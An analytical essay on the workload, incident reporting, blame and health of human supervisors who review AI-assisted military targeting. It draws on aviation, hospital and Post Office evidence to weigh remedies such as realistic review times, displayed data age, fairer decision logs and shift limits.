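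These figures are illustrative and do not describe the first day of the Iran war, because the staff had been reviewing candidate targets for days beforehand. With three days to review 1,000 targets, ten people on duty would have about 43 minutes per target, before subtracting breaks.

Reviewers also have less time than average for each target when many arrive at once. If 400 of the targets arrive in the last four hours before a deadline, ten reviewers have six minutes for each, even if nobody takes a break. Some targets also need far more time than others. If 900 take five minutes and 100 take an hour, the total is 10,500 minutes, which ten reviewers can just manage with breaks. But they would have to know in advance which 100 were difficult, and they could miss some because a school that the database labels as a military base looks like an easy case.

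Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (2026), a commentary on legal accountability, calls for a "time test", under which legal reviews would set realistic standards for how long a person needs to assess a target. The article offers no data on what those standards should be, but a minimum would still expose the worst cases, such as 20-second reviews of folders that take five minutes to read.

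Having enough time for a review is only weak evidence that the review was sound. A reviewer can spend 14 minutes on a folder in which every page draws on the same outdated record. They may also be in the eleventh hour of a shift, or have stopped expecting to find errors.

Airports measure scrutiny more directly, by using software to add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording how many the screeners catch. An army could do the same in exercises, using targets with known errors such as an old picture or an unmarked clinic. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 errors when they have 15 minutes per target and only nine when they have five, the commander can estimate how many more errors they will miss at a faster pace. Adding false targets to a real list would be much more dangerous, because somebody might strike one.

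### Who reports a mistake?

Suppose an analyst realises at the end of a shift that they approved a target using a three-year-old picture. Bad weather has delayed the strike, so nobody has been hurt. If the analyst reports the mistake, the commander can check the target list for other old pictures. But an analyst who expects a charge of dereliction may correct the folder and say nothing.

Danish aviation provides some of the clearest figures on how this fear affects reporting. In 1997, a freedom-of-information law forced the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to a presentation by Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). In 2001, parliament made reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. Reports of flight incidents then rose by more than 75 percent, according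 to a conference paper published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

Removing the threat of punishment may explain only part of this rise, because the same law also made reporting compulsory. The earlier fall also followed publicity rather than harsher penalties. If reporting was still at half its 1996 level when the law changed, a 75 percent rise would have brought it to only about 88 percent of that level.

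Hospital research helps explain why people keep quiet. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, describes nurses who feared discipline, demotion, dismissal or legal action. *From blame to learning* adds that health workers often doubt a report will improve anything. That doubt would have been justified at Minab, where one analyst reportedly recorded the changes at the site but the official database stayed the same.

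Fear can also affect what people leave out of a report. In *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, staff described conflicts with colleagues as important, but the incident reports seldom mentioned them. Similarly, a targeting cell's report might mention the old picture but not the colonel who told everyone to hurry.

Attitudes can improve. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, cites ambulance staff who said that a culture of blame had been replaced by one in which they felt supported to report incidents. None of this research involved targeting staff, who also work under military discipline and secrecy.

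Protection for people who report mistakes needs limits. The Danish law did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. An army could similarly protect people who report near misses, and separately investigate strikes that kill civilians. It would have to keep its promise of protection, because people will stop reporting if prosecutors can use their reports against them. *Procedural justice for all*, an article on European aviation, raises the same concern about trust.

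### When blame makes people ill

Horizon, the accounting system used in British Post Office branches, sometimes showed losses that did not exist. For years, the Post Office held branch managers liable for these losses, and courts convicted hundreds of the managers. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes consequences that ranged from liability for small sums to wrongful imprisonment.

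In a survey of 101 victims of the Post Office scandal, 67 percent had clinically significant symptoms of post-traumatic stress and 60 percent had clinically significant symptoms of depression, according to the University of Exeter's *Post Office Scandal victims suffering from PTSD and depression, study shows*. Victims had these symptoms whatever the outcome of their cases. BBC News' *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that the inquiry's chair found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that more than 13 may have killed themselves. *Psychological support for people affected by scandals* quotes the inquiry as calling psychiatric harm "a very likely consequence of investigation, prosecution, conviction and sentence".

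Many of these people also lost money, work or their freedom, so the survey cannot show how much harm came from the blame itself. *Psychological impact of being wrongfully accused of criminal offences* (Brooks and Greenberg, 2020) reviewed 20 papers and found similar problems, but most of the studies were small and relied on interviews. A study of ten care workers whose employers suspended and later cleared them may be the closest to a supervisor's situation. Six felt that others had labelled them guilty both during the investigation and afterwards.

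Unlike the Post Office branch managers, who were blamed for losses that never happened, the supervisor did approve the strike that killed the patients in the clinic. Some of the supervisor's distress would remain even if nobody blamed them. Unfair blame could plausibly make it worse, though nobody appears to have studied this in targeting staff.

Brooks and Greenberg also found that people had particular trouble recovering their sense of who they were without a formal apology or public statement of their innocence. If an army publicly blames a supervisor and later discovers that the screen showed the wrong date, it owes that person a public correction. The correction would also tell the victims' families more about why their relatives died.

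### What does an armed force owe its supervisors?

A military that gives its supervisors 80 targets an hour to review and no breaks endangers their health, which wrongs them even if every strike hits the right building. It also becomes partly responsible for the mistakes that such conditions make likely, because whoever plans the shifts can foresee those mistakes and has more power to prevent them than the supervisor who works the shifts. It is less certain whether supervisors could go to court to enforce the military's duty to protect their health.

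Devitt points to *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, a 2013 case in the UK Supreme Court. The families of soldiers who had died in Iraq, some in lightly armoured Land Rovers and one when a British tank fired on another, sued over the army's equipment and training. The court allowed the claims to proceed and said that judges could more easily fault decisions made before deployment, when there was time to assess the risks, than decisions made in the field. By that reasoning, a court could more easily fault a ministry for buying targeting software without working out how many reviewers it would need than a commander for cancelling breaks during a missile attack.

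A supervisor who sued over moral injury would still have a difficult case. English law does not compensate guilt or distress alone, so the supervisor would need a recognised psychiatric illness, and moral injury is not one. In 2003, the High Court largely rejected claims by a large group of veterans that the Ministry of Defence had failed to prevent or treat their post-traumatic stress. American service members normally cannot sue their government, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that it is not liable for injuries arising from their service.

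Some evidence suggests that armed forces have neglected this duty. For *Killing, living with killing and moral injury*, Lambert (2024) interviewed 15 British veterans, mostly attack-helicopter crew who had served in Afghanistan, and collected 30 questionnaires. He found no formal ethics training, and none of the respondents had received support for moral injury since leaving. One pilot said the targeting cell presented targets as "a ready-made operational engagement", with permission to fire already in place. A supervisor might describe AI-assisted targeting the same way if the software supplies the target, the label and the choice of weapon.

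The sample is small, and Lambert served in the same campaign. His study documents what these crews lacked, but it cannot show that training or support would have protected them.

### Two tools for one targeting cell

To find dangerous working conditions before they contribute to a wrong strike, Devitt proposes a workplace-safety assessment and her interview about how people experience their decisions. She reports no trial of either.

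The interview extends the critical decision method, an established technique in which an interviewer takes someone back through a difficult decision they made. Suppose ten analysts have just finished an exercise in which a building labeled a warehouse turned out to be a clinic. The interviewer and one analyst would first reconstruct what happened and mark each choice the analyst made, such as confirming the label, accepting the estimate of civilian harm and nominating the target.

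At each point, the interviewer asks whether the analyst felt responsible, free and capable. If a feeling disappeared, the analyst describes exactly when and why. For example, the analyst may say that they felt capable throughout, but stopped feeling free when a countdown appeared on the screen and stopped feeling responsible when a lawyer's tick appeared on the folder.

Devitt recommends combining these answers with existing tests of situational awareness, or how well people understand what is happening around them. In one such test, testers freeze a simulation and ask the analyst what is on the screen and what it means. If the analyst thought the three-year-old picture was from last week, they felt capable while missing an essential fact. This is more worrying than anything the interview or the test could show alone. The staff can then remove the countdown, move the date to the top of the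 picture and run the exercise again with different analysts.

Researchers developed the safety assessment for civilian employers in New South Wales, Australia. It covers three stages of an AI system's life: the idea, its development and its use. At each stage, the assessor identifies and rates specific risks in three areas: the human condition, worker safety and oversight. The human condition includes fairness and well-being. Worker safety also covers privacy and reliability. Oversight covers whether people can understand and challenge the system, and who is accountable for it.

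When the software is still an idea, the assessor might find that the army plans to cut the cell from 20 reviewers on duty to ten without reducing the number of targets. During development, they might find that analysts cannot check a recommendation without using the same software. Once the software is in use, the commander might drop the second check after six months without a known error. The analysts might also lose their skill at identifying vehicles by eye because they no longer practise it.

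The assessor could rate the loss of the second check as a high risk, recommend restoring it, and suggest a monthly exercise without the software to keep the analysts in practice. They should also look at how much control the analysts have over their pace. Devitt notes that demanding work causes less strain when people can choose the order and speed of their tasks. Giving analysts this control may be the hardest recommendation for a commander to accept, because armies mostly want AI in order to go faster.

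Both tools depend on the honesty of the organisation that uses them. If assessors warn in March that the cell is overloaded and the cell strikes a clinic in June, investigators can use their assessment to show what the commander knew. This gives the commander a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason not to commission an assessment. An outside inspector with the power to require assessments would help.

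### Do the remedies work?

In January 2026, a NATO research group presented 17 possible ways to ensure meaningful human control, including better technical design and training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Most of the changes that would help a supervisor in a targeting cell have been tested only in other fields, if at all.

Some experimental evidence supports asking people for their own judgment before they see the machine's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing ingredients, with advice from a simulated AI. Some versions of the task encouraged people to think before accepting the advice, for instance by making them answer first. As a group, these versions led people to follow wrong advice less often than simply showing the advice with an explanation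 did, but people liked these versions less. The West Point cadets also answered first, and some still switched to the AI's wrong answer. In a targeting cell, reviewers would first have to see the picture without the yellow box and the label, which would add time to every check.

Displaying the age of the data is easy, but no published trial appears to have tested it on targeting staff. Commanders reportedly set aside warnings before Minab, which suggests that people in a hurry can ignore such a display. A stricter system would block approval until somebody had checked a recent picture. If 300 of the 1,000 targets had old pictures and each took 20 minutes to recheck, the work would take 6,000 minutes, more than half of what ten reviewers on duty can do in a day with breaks. The commander would have to add staff, delay the attack or drop targets.

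A right to refuse is useful only if refusing can change what happens. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", options that give an overseer no real influence. A button that sends a target back for checking may be easier to use than one that rejects it, because the supervisor doesn't have to accuse anyone of planning an unlawful attack. The commander should also monitor how often supervisors send targets back. If about 5 percent of nominations are wrong and a cell approves 2,000 in a row without sending one back, its reviewers are either afraid to object or not examining the nominations.

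In a 2004 trial led by Christopher Landrigan, junior doctors in intensive care made 36 percent more serious errors on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one with shorter shifts. But in a later trial in six children's intensive care units, published in 2020, doctors made more errors on the schedule without 24-hour shifts. They also had more patients each on that schedule, an average of 8.8 instead of 6.7, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. An army that shortens supervisors' shifts without also reducing the number of targets per person may therefore not reduce errors.

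Decision logs could protect a supervisor or help to convict them, depending on what they record. Longo warns that logs and reviews may show control only on paper. A log that shows only "approved, 02:14" makes the last person to click look responsible for everything. A fairer log would also record what was on the screen, how old the data was, which warnings the system held but did not display, and how many hours the supervisor had worked. The supervisor's lawyer would also need access to the log. Records from the Post Office's Horizon system helped to convict innocent people partly because English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

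Some developers want to monitor the supervisor too. Longo describes work on systems that estimate an operator's mental state, for example from brain signals, and transfer tasks to the machine when the workload becomes too high. A commander could also use these estimates to decide when to relieve an operator. But transferring tasks would give the machine more autonomy just when the operator was least able to check it. A prosecutor might also seek the brain data later.

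The evidence on care after strikes is not encouraging. Britain's armed forces use Trauma Risk Management, which trains colleagues to talk to people after a traumatic event and refer them for help if they need it. A randomised trial on 12 Royal Navy warships, published in 2010, found no clear benefit to mental health and no harm. The sailors saw few traumatic events during the trial, so it is weak evidence of how the programme would work for a targeting cell that has just struck a clinic.

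Devitt suggests using AI to limit how much disturbing footage each person sees, or to divide the footage among the team. This seems reasonable for assessing damage after a strike. It would be risky before a strike, because a supervisor might not see that a child is present.

### Does concern for supervisors excuse them?

The families of 12 patients who died in a clinic may not care how tired the supervisor was. They could fairly object that an inquiry full of sympathy for exhausted analysts treats the people who killed their relatives as the victims.

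A supervisor's workload and health can affect blame in three ways. They can excuse the supervisor, which removes the blame, if nobody could fairly have expected the supervisor to do better. They can mitigate, which reduces the blame or the penalty, although the supervisor still did wrong. They can also shift responsibility, if someone else should answer for some or all of the failure.

Suppose a supervisor in the eleventh hour of a sixth consecutive night shift overlooks the ambulances in a video and approves the strike. If they had told the commander that they could no longer concentrate, and the commander had ordered them to carry on, they have a good excuse, and most of the responsibility shifts to the commander. If they knew they were too tired and a colleague was free to take over, but they didn't want to look weak, their exhaustion lessens their blame but doesn't excuse them. A commander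 who scheduled six nights in a row may be at fault in either case.

Fatigue would not excuse the same supervisor for knowingly approving a strike on a clinic. Fatigue, illness or distress is relevant to blame only if it affected what the person could notice, understand or do. Distress that began after the strike cannot excuse the approval, although it may be a reason for treatment or a gentler interview.

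The commander's fault for a strike does not necessarily reduce the supervisor's, because blame does not have to be divided between them. Excusing the supervisor also does not reduce what the state owes the victims.

The objection applies more strongly to how institutions behave in practice. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* notes that employees may mistake a "just culture", in which organisations try to learn from honest mistakes without ignoring misconduct, for leniency. Leaders can exploit the same confusion by blaming a strike on "fatigue" or "tempo" without acknowledging that someone planned the shifts and set the pace. When an inquiry mentions fatigue, as the one into the Kunduz strike did, the victims' families also need to know who was tired, who had set their hours, and whether that person could have taken them off duty.
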